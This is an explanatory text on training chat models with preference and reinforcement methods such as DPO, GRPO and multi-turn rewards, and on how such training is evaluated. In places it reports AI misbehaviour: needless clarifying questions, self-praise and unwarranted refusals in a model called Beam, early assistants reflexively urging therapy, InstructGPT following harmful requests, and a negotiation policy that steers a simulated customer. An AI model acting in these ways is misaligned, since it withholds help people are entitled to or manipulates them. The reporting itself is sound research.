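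REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response's score with the average score of the others. The best response in the example has an advantage of 1.0 − 0.417 = 0.583, which is 4/3 of its advantage under GRPO without division. This factor is the same for all four responses, so in this case RLOO differs from Dr. GRPO only by a constant factor, which a change in the learning rate would cancel.

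### DPO: fitting the policy directly to comparisons

PPO and GRPO use human comparisons only through a reward model. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the ideal policy for the KL-penalised objective, π* = π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of that policy:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

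Nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over all possible responses. But, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains, it is the same for any two responses to one prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only that difference. Replacing π* with the policy in training and putting the result into the reward model's loss gives

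L = −log σ( β · log[ π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ] − β · log[ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The policy now doubles as a reward model. The score it implies for a response, up to a constant, is β times the amount by which its log-probability has risen since the start of training.

Suppose a labeler prefers the firm message to the sympathetic one, and β is 0.1. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implied scores are zero and the predicted chance that the labeler prefers the firm message is 50%. If training raises the log-probability of the firm message by 2 and lowers that of the sympathetic one by 1, the implied scores become 0.2 and −0.1. The difference of 0.3 corresponds to a 57% chance. As in reward model training, the update is largest for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly.

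DPO needs only the policy and a reference model, with no reward model, value model or rollouts. A developer can compute the reference model's probabilities once and store them. Training is then much like supervised fine-tuning on pairs, which is why DPO became popular with academic groups and small companies.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one loses more probability. Because probabilities sum to 1, the lost share goes to other responses, possibly ones that no labeller has seen. Some developers add a supervised fine-tuning term on the chosen response to prevent this. Lanchantin and colleagues tried it on mathematics with freshly sampled responses and saw no benefit, because the chosen responses had not lost much probability.

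### Offline and online training compared

Basic DPO is offline, meaning it learns from a fixed set of responses, while PPO and GRPO are online, meaning they keep sampling from the current policy. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a theorem that offline methods need data covering every kind of good response to be sure of reaching the best policy, while online methods need only partial coverage. Online training therefore has a theoretical advantage when the fixed set is narrow.

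If labelers compared the sympathetic message only with the general advice, DPO would train the model to prefer sympathy to advice. The model would learn nothing directly about the firm message, which is the best of the three. An online method would sometimes sample the firm message and could reward it if the reward model judged it correctly.

DPO can also train on fresh responses. In online DPO, the policy writes several responses, a reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains the policy on that pair. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues that, if the batches are large enough, each update brings the policy closer to the target, so its next batch contains more relevant responses and the next update is more accurate.

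#### The same scorer, with older or newer responses

Lanchantin and colleagues isolated the effect of fresh responses in chat training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on real users' prompts from WildChat and used the same public reward model to judge responses in every run. For offline DPO, they generated all the responses before training. For semi-online DPO, they updated the response-writing copy of the model every 5 or 10 steps. GPT-4 judged the responses on AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, and GPT-4o judged those on Arena-Hard.

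| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Using fresh responses made a much larger difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Online DPO was better on one benchmark and GRPO on the other. On mathematics, offline DPO raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 53.7%, while all the online and semi-online methods reached 57% to 59%, even when the copy of the model that wrote the responses was updated only every 100 steps. On chat prompts, training was unstable when the copy was updated that rarely.

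Slightly old responses are therefore good enough, and using them avoids leaving expensive hardware idle until every rollout finishes. When Reflection trained Beam's agentic copy, about 2% of rollouts took more than an hour, against a median of 12 minutes. Reflection let unfinished rollouts continue while the weights changed, and the sampled tokens were on average five versions behind the policy in training.

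#### The same human comparisons, with and without a reward model

He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, found a much smaller difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 170,000 human comparisons of assistant dialogues published by Anthropic. The offline methods learned directly from the comparisons, while the online ones used a reward model trained on them. GPT-5.2 preferred the offline models' responses to the SFT model's 83.0% to 84.5% of the time, and the online models' responses 80.9% to 84.6% of the time. On a second dataset with AI preferences, the ranges were 69.1% to 72.8% for the offline models and 68.9% to 74.8% for the online ones.

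The two experiments used different data for offline training, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model to label the responses in every run, so online training had newer responses without any loss in label quality. In He and colleagues' work, offline training used human judgements, while online training relied on an imperfect approximation of them.

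He and colleagues also varied how far each policy moved from the reference model. At the same small KL divergence, DPO won more often than GRPO. As the DPO policy moved further from the reference model, it became steadily better at predicting human choices on held-out pairs, but its own responses peaked in quality and then got worse. A policy can evidently learn to rank other models' responses without learning to write better ones. GRPO's win rate kept rising over the range they tested.

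The proposed remedy, Ultra-DPO, trains on the human comparisons and also on newly sampled responses, using the policy's own implied scores as rewards. It won 87.8% of comparisons on the first dataset and 78.4% on the second, more than any other method. Comparisons in papers that introduce a new method tend to favour it, so an independent test would be stronger evidence than these results.

#### Model size and variants of the loss

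The online advantage may also shrink in larger models. *Aletheia* (2026), which trained models to judge code, found that GRPO led DPO by 23.3 points with 1.5 billion parameters but by only 6.7 with 14 billion. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared 1.5-billion-parameter models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that a GRPO variant scored 58.0% and DPO 49.1%. Li did not run online training on the study's larger models, so the experiment can't show whether the lead would have lasted.

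Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to the DPO loss. Li tested the original and 19 variants, with five runs each, and no variant was significantly better than the original. SimPO, which drops the reference model and corrects for length, was 11.5 points worse. When the model had 7 billion parameters, however, SimPO came first at 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9%. The spread between methods was 19 points on GSM8K but only about half a point on tests unlike the training problems. These are mathematics results, but they are a good reason to distrust any ranking of algorithms that comes from one model and one benchmark.

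Offline DPO suits a chat model best when good human comparisons are available, computing power is limited and the model needs only a modest change. Online training is better when the policy has to change more and the scorer stays reliable on unseen responses. Semi-online DPO gives most of the benefit of online training with less computation.

### What training amplifies

Reflection borrowed an equation from population genetics to predict how fast a behaviour spreads through a policy's rollouts during online training.

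Let p be the share of rollouts that show the behaviour, such as ending with a follow-up question. Let g be its reward advantage, meaning how many standard deviations its average reward lies above that of the other rollouts in the group. The average advantage is then (1 − p) · g for rollouts with the behaviour and −p · g for the rest. Each kind gains weight in proportion to its frequency times its average advantage, so the behaviour gains p · (1 − p) · g and the alternatives lose the same amount. The log-odds of the behaviour therefore change at a rate of

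2k · g · p · (1 − p)

where k is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The behaviour spreads if g is positive, dies out if g is negative and stays at its original frequency if g is zero.

Rare behaviours spread very slowly. With g held constant, growing from 10% of rollouts to 50% takes about 13 units of training time, while starting from 1% takes 108 units and starting from 0.1% takes about 1,010. At p = 0, the rate is zero however large the reward would have been. The ideal policy, by contrast, multiplies the odds of a rewarded response by the same factor whether it was common or rare. Two behaviours with the same reward can eventually reach the same frequency, but the rarer one needs much more training, and most runs stop long before it gets there.

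The value of g measures association, not causation. If good answers happen to contain more bullet points, bullet points have a positive g and become more common along with the good answers, even if they don't affect the judge's scores.

#### How well the equation predicts

Reflection estimates p and g from a few dozen groups of rollouts before training starts, and fits k on one completed run. It reports that the equation correctly predicted whether various unwanted behaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. It used such predictions to choose filters and reward changes that reduced unnecessary markdown and template-like answers.

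The numerical evidence is for a companion equation, which predicts gains from the spread of rewards. Across 318 runs, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the pass@k ceiling, the score the starting model would get if only its best of k attempts counted. The spread indicates how fast training can achieve the improvement that the ceiling allows. The squared correlations show that the companion equation accounts for about 62% of the variation in gains and the ceiling for about 21%.

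#### Why the starting model matters

Reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a behaviour that never appears in rollouts, so Reflection first trained Beam on examples of declining questions. Using examples to raise a behaviour from almost none to a few per cent of rollouts can greatly reduce the amount of reinforcement learning needed.

Starting models with the same score can also improve at different rates. Reflection rewrote the reasoning in its conversational fine-tuning examples to be more concise and less formulaic. This did not change the model's initial score on an internal test of conversation quality, but the score then rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning recipe. Reflection found this surprising and does not give a cause. The rollouts may have been more varied, which would have given the judge more differences to reward.

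A behaviour can still arise on prompts where it was absent, but only as a side effect of rewarding something similar on other prompts. This happens because all behaviours share the same weights. Beam's needless questions in ordinary conversation arose this way.

### Merging a conversational model with a reasoning model

Shared weights also make it hard to train one model for several purposes in turn. Lanchantin and colleagues trained the same starting model with online DPO on chat prompts, mathematics prompts or both.

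| Training prompts | MATH-500 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 61.2 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 57.1 |

Chat training alone made the model much worse at mathematics and erased the gains from earlier mathematics training. Mixing chat and mathematics prompts, or training on mathematics last, avoided most of the damage.

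Reflection instead trained Beam's conversational and agentic copies separately, then merged them by on-policy distillation. This let it run and evaluate each kind of training on its own schedule. The merged model, or student, began with supervised fine-tuning on both copies' data and on responses the copies had written. This step alone did not recover both copies' abilities.

In the distillation itself, the student writes a response, and one of the two copies acts as its teacher. The teacher reads the student's text and computes its own probabilities for every possible next token at each position. Training then reduces the KL divergence between the two distributions:

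Σ π_student(v) · log( π_student(v) / π_teacher(v) )

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. If the student gives two possible words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.31 nats, and the update shifts the student towards the first word. No reward is involved. Reinforcement learning gives the model one number per response, whereas distillation corrects it at every token. And because the student writes the text, the corrections apply to situations that it actually gets into, including its own mistakes.

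The type of task determines which teacher supervises the student. The agentic copy supervises all coding, mathematics and search, and the conversational copy supervises all ordinary conversation, safety and factual questions that call for admitting ignorance. For instruction following and long documents, either teacher is equally likely to supervise a response. On these shared tasks, training moves the student towards making a token's probability proportional to the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities, so a token that either teacher would almost never produce becomes rare.

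| Benchmark | Agentic copy | Conversational copy | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| AA-Omniscience (facts, with a penalty for errors) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

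The merged model roughly matches the better teacher on most of these tests and sometimes beats it. It falls short most clearly on DeepSWE, by about three points.

A merged model could still behave like two models, switching between them based on how the prompt looks. Reflection tested for this "split-braining" by placing hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts. The models still reasoned well, but they sometimes ignored small changes to the request, such as a different output format, and needed stronger conversational cues before they behaved like the conversational copy. A user who asks a difficult technical question in a casual chat may therefore get a correct answer that isn't presented the way they wanted.

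## Rewarding whole conversations

The rewards described so far mostly score one reply at a time. But a reply also affects what the user says next, and one that looks worse at first can lead to a better result a few turns later.

Suppose a user writes, "Can you write to my landlord about the boiler?" They might want a repair date, a rent reduction or permission to hire someone themselves. The policy could guess and draft a message, or ask what they want. A judge who sees only these two replies might give the draft 0.6 and the question 0.3, because the draft at least attempts the task.

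Now suppose the judge waits three turns and scores the outcome. A correct guess scores 0.9. A wrong guess scores 0.6, because the user has to read the draft and explain the mistake. If the policy guesses right 40% of the time, drafting averages 0.72. Asking first scores 0.85, slightly less than a correct guess because it takes an extra turn. Training on outcomes would therefore encourage asking rather than drafting, which the immediate scores favor. With these numbers, drafting is better only if the guess is right more than 83% of the time, so a good policy asks about some requests and answers others directly.

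In an example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into tokens. One reply supplied code that also converted the text to lower case and deleted common words, which the user had not requested. Another reply first asked the user about such choices. The code scored higher for immediate helpfulness, but the question scored much higher once the reward included two or three simulated further turns.

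### The multi-turn objective

Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the user's messages and m₁, m₂ and so on the policy's replies. The conversation so far, up to and including the user's latest message uⱼ, is hⱼ. The objective becomes

J(π) = E[ R(u₁, m₁, …, u_K, m_K) ] − β · E[ Σⱼ log( π(mⱼ | hⱼ) / π_ref(mⱼ | hⱼ) ) ]

R scores the finished conversation, and both averages are taken over conversations that the policy and the user produce together. The KL penalty is now a sum over turns. The probability of a conversation also includes the probabilities of the user's messages, but these depend only on the conversation so far, not on which model is replying, so they cancel in the ratio.

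Training on stored conversations does not achieve this by itself. The policy may read a long history before it replies, but its reply does not affect what happens next.

A single score for a whole conversation also doesn't show which replies raised or lowered it, a difficulty known as the credit-assignment problem. The same problem arises among the tokens of one reply, but in a conversation the user's unpredictable messages also affect the score. GRPO can give every reply in a conversation the same advantage. PPO can use its value model's estimates of the final reward, so that a reply's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. If the policy currently asks and drafts equally often in the landlord example, the value before its reply is 0.785, so asking has an advantage of 0.065 and drafting has an advantage of −0.065.

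### Comparing finished conversations

An early approach extended human comparisons from replies to whole conversations. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that a labeler can't judge a clarifying question without seeing the user's answer and how the model uses it. In their method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), the policy holds two conversations from the same starting point and a preference model compares the finished transcripts. A value model estimates how each reply affected the result.

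MTPO looks for a policy whose conversations people would prefer, on average, to those of any other policy. The method does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption that preferences fit on a single scale. Shani and colleagues proved that a simplified version converges to such a policy, after allowing for the KL penalty. They also tested multi-turn RLHF, which trains an ordinary reward model on the same comparisons of whole conversations.

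In Shani and colleagues' main experiment, the policy played a teacher and another language model played a student with a preferred way of learning, such as class discussion. The teacher wasn't given this preference at the start. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preference judgements for training and evaluated the results. For comparison, the researchers trained a single-turn version on judgements of individual replies, though they had prompted Gemini to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation.

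With 3-billion-parameter models, multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn RLHF in 82% of comparisons, and the best version of MTPO beat single-turn RLHF in more than 90%. With 770-million-parameter models, the figures were 55% and 72%. The multi-turn methods also beat another single-turn baseline, which continued both conversations to the end before comparing them. One likely reason is that those continuations came from an earlier policy, so they became less informative as the policy changed.

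No people took part, so the experiment shows that the policy learned to teach in ways that Gemini judged to be good. A second experiment trained a car dealer to get the highest price from a simulated customer. With learned models of the comparisons, MTPO reached an average price score of 58.6, about the same as the 58.4 from training directly on the price. This experiment also illustrates the risk that multi-turn rewards may train a policy to steer the other speaker towards an outcome that speaker would not choose.

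### Simulating what happens next

CollabLLM scores a reply by simulating the rest of the conversation. Its multiturn-aware reward is

MR(mⱼ) = E[ R(hⱼ, mⱼ, future turns) ]

which is the value after the reply, estimated by sampling instead of by a value model. A language model plays the user, with a hidden goal such as a particular article to write. The conversation's reward is

R = task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + judge's rating

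The middle term, weighted by λ, penalises the amount of text the user has to read and write. The judge rates how engaging the conversation was. Because the simulation starts from a particular reply, the reward applies to that reply, which largely avoids the credit-assignment problem.

The drawback is the extra computation. Scoring four candidate replies, each with three simulated futures of two turns, takes 24 extra exchanges for one turn of training. Wu and colleagues therefore limited how far ahead they simulated, and found that two turns gave a good balance between quality and computation.

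They trained Llama-3.1-8B with several algorithms. The table compares the version trained with online DPO to the original model and to the original model prompted to ask questions.

| | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: accuracy | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
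| Mathematics: tokens per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| Documents: interactivity (AI judge) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The largest gain is in interactivity, which is close to what the reward measured directly. The gains in task success are smaller but more convincing. In another test, 201 people wrote documents with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. One participant complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

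A test on ambiguous and clear questions suggests that this complaint was part of a wider pattern. After training on coding conversations, the model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. Wu and colleagues give the two kinds of question equal weight, and by that measure the trained model is better at deciding when to ask. If asking unnecessarily is as bad as failing to ask when needed, the trained model does better only when at least a third of questions are ambiguous. The original model could therefore do better in ordinary use, where most requests may be clear.

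### Reward models for conversations

Simulated conversations need to be scored. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, point out that most public preference data contain either single replies or conversations that differ only in the last reply. A reward model trained on such data can learn little about how quality varies across a conversation.

MUSIC generates the missing pairs automatically. It takes the beginning of an existing conversation and has Gemini 1.5 Pro continue it in two branches, playing both speakers for up to five more turns. In one branch, the assistant answers normally. In the other, it invents a slightly different question at every turn and answers that instead, so its replies read well but don't address what the user asked. Li and colleagues added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture.

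They tested it with best-of-N sampling at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the resulting conversations better than those selected by a reward model trained only on the ordinary pairs, and the gap generally widened as N rose from 2 to 8. Accuracy on the original RewardBench, which mostly tests single replies, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%.

The extra pairs therefore did not worsen single-turn judgement, but the evidence that they improved multi-turn judgement is weaker. The same model generated the conversations and judged the final test. Every reply in the worse branch is also bad on its own, so a reward model could identify that branch without learning to notice contradictions or forgotten details. Li and colleagues did not train a policy against the new reward model, and success in best-of-N sampling is a poor predictor of success in reinforcement learning.

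### What the policy learns from a simulated user

Most of these methods depend on a simulated user, usually a language model instructed to play one. Such models behave differently from people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, then gave 31 simulators the same tasks. They combined similarity in behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

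Simulated users were too cooperative and too alike. They tended to give all their details at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of objecting. This made the tasks easier, so agents succeeded more often than they did with people. Simulators also gave higher ratings than people did, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much this matters for training. They used GRPO to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant in conversations of up to five turns, changing only the simulator. Three simulators were role-playing models, and the fourth had been trained to predict real users' messages in WildChat. The first two columns of results show AI judges' scores out of 100 when the assistant talked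 to a simulator. The other columns show how often the trained assistant beat the untrained one on a benchmark of WildChat tasks and in a study with 283 people.

| Simulator used in training | With basic role-play | With fine-tuned simulator | Benchmark wins | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Basic role-play | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play, real opening message | 87.6 | 78.2 | 59.9% | – |
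| Role-play with personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 61.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with a basic role-play simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people liked it no more than the untrained assistant. Much of what it learned was evidently specific to that simulator. Its score with the fine-tuned simulator also rose by 12 points without a matching gain in people's choices, so the AI judges probably contributed to the gap between the scores and people's preferences.

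The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did better with every simulator, including those not used in its training. Its lead was largest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics and coding, where knowing how to solve the problem matters more than interacting well with the user. Using a larger role-playing model did not significantly improve results, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised benchmark wins from 67.9% to 75.0%.

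People did like CollabLLM after it was trained with a role-playing simulator, and Suh and colleagues used the same three kinds of writing task. The starting models, rewards and training methods all differed, so it isn't clear which explains the different results. A role-playing simulator can evidently be good enough in some cases, but a high score from the simulator doesn't prove that it is.

Fine-tuned simulators can be less realistic than general-purpose models. In the customer-service tasks, UserLM-8B, which also learned from WildChat users, scored 62.0 on the index that Zhou and colleagues used, well below the best general-purpose model. A simulated customer has to stick to a particular story and set of facts, and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) notes that trained simulators are harder to adapt to new user profiles. Fine-tuned simulators seem best suited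 to open-ended chat, where Suh and colleagues tested them. Rewards based on real users' reactions would avoid the need for a simulator, but they can encourage flattery.

### Multi-turn training in Beam

Reflection used simulated users to train Beam's conversational copy on tool-use tasks such as customer service. In 59% of these tasks, the model had to talk to a user who might reveal a necessary detail only when asked. These conversations averaged about 13 turns and 30 tool calls, and the model received a reward of 1 only if the result met every criterion. Reflection also checked that the simulated user could not give away the expected answer.

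Training on these tasks led Beam to ask needless questions in ordinary conversation. CollabLLM's extra questions on clear requests are a milder case of the same habit carried over from training. The training reinforced asking questions in general more than judging when to ask them.

In response, Reflection added two graders, one for unnecessary content and one for withheld content. They also penalised the model for praising its own answers and for unwarranted refusals. Reflection reports that the penalties reduced both follow-up questions and clarifications.

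They applied to the helpfulness reward, for which Reflection cut every conversation down to the user's first message. The reward therefore covered a single reply, and the judges never saw how the conversation would have continued. The judges could recognise an obviously needless question, but in a case like the vague landlord request they had to guess whether asking would help. This may have discouraged some useful questions along with the needless ones.

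Part of Beam's training on longer chats was supervised fine-tuning on simulated conversations of 1 to 32 turns. Reflection cut these off at the first verbatim repetition or unnecessary follow-up so that the model would not learn to imitate either.

A separate part of the reinforcement learning dealt with instructions that persist or change. It covered four situations, shown here with possible examples:

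- An instruction applies throughout, such as keeping every draft under 100 words.
- An instruction applies only under a condition, such as adding a reminder about photographs whenever the user mentions damage.
- A lasting instruction combines with a request for one turn, such as a draft under 100 words that is also in French.
- A new instruction replaces an old one, such as raising the limit to 200 words.

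The policy received a stored conversation and wrote only the last reply. A judge checked that reply against the instructions still in force, and the reward was 1 if it followed all of them and 0 otherwise. This avoids the credit-assignment problem and the need for a realistic simulator during reinforcement learning. However, the policy never has to continue a conversation shaped by its own earlier replies.

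### Spoken dialogue

In speech, a sensible reply can still sound robotic, unclear or emotionally wrong. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train a spoken dialogue model on about 166,000 preference pairs built from recorded telephone conversations, with separate sets for content, naturalness, intelligibility and emotion. In the last three sets, both responses in each pair had the same words, so the model could learn only from differences in sound.

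| Rewards used in training | Content (AI judge) | Naturalness (automatic estimate) | Word error rate | Emotion rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1% | 2.29 |
| Only the quality in that column | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3% | 1.98 |
| Content, naturalness and intelligibility | 6.29 | 2.85 | 1.0% | – |
| All four | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7% | 3.00 |

The word error rate compares the words the model was supposed to say with a transcript of its speech. Most qualities improved together, but with all four rewards the emotional match was worse than before training, even though one of the rewards targeted it. Arora and colleagues suggest that the content reward encouraged safe, generic replies that left less room for expression.

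Some systems listen and speak at the same time, producing a reply in short blocks, sometimes before the user has finished. Because half a sentence is hard to score, Arora and colleagues compared complete replies and added up the log-probabilities of their blocks, which let the preference affect every block. The judge's score for such a model rose only from 5.95 to 6.00, though the model's wording moved closer to the human replies. None of the four rewards measured timing, such as whether the model interrupted or left an awkward pause. The paper mentions an earlier system, ORISE, that rewarded turn-taking with rules applied to the audio.

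StepFun trained StepAudio 2.5's live conversation mode with a PPO-style algorithm on a mixture of multi-turn dialogues and single prompts. According to the *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report*, the dialogues encourage consistency between turns, while the single prompts leave room for longer reasoning. Before this stage, supervised fine-tuning taught the model to respond to hesitation, laughter, sighs and changes of pace. People who talked to it through a mobile app rated it 10 points above the next-best system. StepFun's separate speech-synthesis model, which also went through reinforcement learning, won 67.6% of comparisons with three competitors. Both results compare finished products, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

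## Gains in helpfulness, accuracy and refusals

A higher reward doesn't prove that responses have improved, so developers also measure quality separately. To find out what reinforcement learning contributed, they have to compare the trained model with the SFT model it started from. Many published results instead compare the trained model with a competitor or with the pre-trained model, so they don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of other differences between the models.

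### Measuring response quality

The most direct way to measure helpfulness is a blind comparison, in which people read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one without knowing which model wrote which. This measures the raters' preferences, and the raters rarely wrote the prompts themselves. Ouyang and colleagues warned that someone who sees only the prompt may misjudge what the user wanted. Raters also overlook errors outside their knowledge. Someone who knows little about housing law could easily prefer a message to a landlord that cites an invented law.

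On public arena sites, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site combines many votes into a rating for each model. Voters know what they wanted, but they can't always tell whether an answer is correct.

An AI judge can compare thousands of responses from every version of a model, which would be far too expensive with people. Its reliability depends on the question. Reflection's safety tests used a judge to decide whether each response answered or refused the request, and the judge matched the majority of three human annotators 91.5% of the time. Judging harm is harder. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) had two AI judges label the same responses, and they gave similar rates of unnecessary refusal but substantially different rates of harmful answers. Some evaluations also correct for judges' preference for long responses.

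Task benchmarks compare answers with known solutions, so scores don't depend on a rater's taste, but they cover only some of what people ask for. About 57% of the requests that OpenAI's customers sent to early versions of InstructGPT were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering, which benchmarks can score most easily. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of benchmark-style tasks. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

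### Converting Elo ratings into win rates

Arenas usually report Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. A difference of 1 between two reward-model scores corresponds to 174 Elo points.

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
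|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 44 | 56% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

As with reward-model scores, only the gaps between ratings matter, so a rating of 1,100 in one arena may indicate a weaker model than 1,000 in another. A rating also doesn't show which requests a model handles well. If half the prompts are requests for poems and half are tax questions, a model that wins on every poem and loses on every tax question gets the same rating as one that wins half of each.

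### InstructGPT in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labelers preferred responses from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

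These figures reflect the whole procedure, including SFT. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model is a better measure of what reinforcement learning added. In Elo terms, InstructGPT leads GPT-3 by about 300 points and the SFT model by about 175. If these gaps are additive, as the Elo formula assumes, reinforcement learning supplied somewhat more than half of the improvement over GPT-3 and SFT the rest.

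Customers had written the test prompts for an earlier version of InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3. Labelers who had provided no training data also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often elicit popular misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often, although the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Some of this gain may come from SFT. InstructGPT still accepted false premises. For example, the largest model offered several theories when asked why it is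 important to eat socks after meditating.

When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that prompt the difference disappeared, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Training had evidently made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. The SFT model was the least toxic, but labelers also liked its continuations least, possibly because many were very short or incoherent. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

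InstructGPT lost some of its ability in reading comprehension and translation, but human comparisons did little to reveal this. Labelers rated the versions trained with and without the extra pre-training text about equally, so their preferences alone would have given a developer no reason to choose the version that kept more of these abilities.

### The helpful and harmless assistant

In the same year, Bai and colleagues built an assistant without SFT on demonstrations. Before reinforcement learning, they only trained the model to behave as if its prompt described a good assistant. Comparing the assistant with the raw model therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning than most comparisons do.

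Small models got worse on benchmarks on average. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained only the question, and did about as well as before when it included worked examples. InstructGPT's losses may differ from these results because the two projects used different tests. Bai and colleagues relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, while InstructGPT lost most on reading comprehension and translation.

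Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Training on both largely solved this, especially for large reward models. An assistant trained only to be helpful was also far easier to provoke into harmful answers.

Many early versions of the assistant, which was trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. The policy's harmlessness scores were already near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still ordinary.

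The data collection method probably contributed. In conversations about harm, crowdworkers chose the more harmful response at every turn to explore bad behavior, so the conversations got worse as they went on and offered few examples of a sensitive request handled well.

### Beam's rating and the check with people

Reflection measured Beam's conversational quality in a private arena. For 455 open-ended prompts, an AI judge calibrated on human preferences compared each model's answers with those of six other models that ranged from weak to strong. Reflection fixed the rating of GLM 5.2, a larger open-weight model, at 1,000.

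Two earlier training recipes collapsed or levelled off, but Beam's rating rose throughout the final run and reached about 1,044. The arena predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM 5.2, and human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time, a modest lead. The close agreement is partly luck, since even 1,000 human comparisons would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

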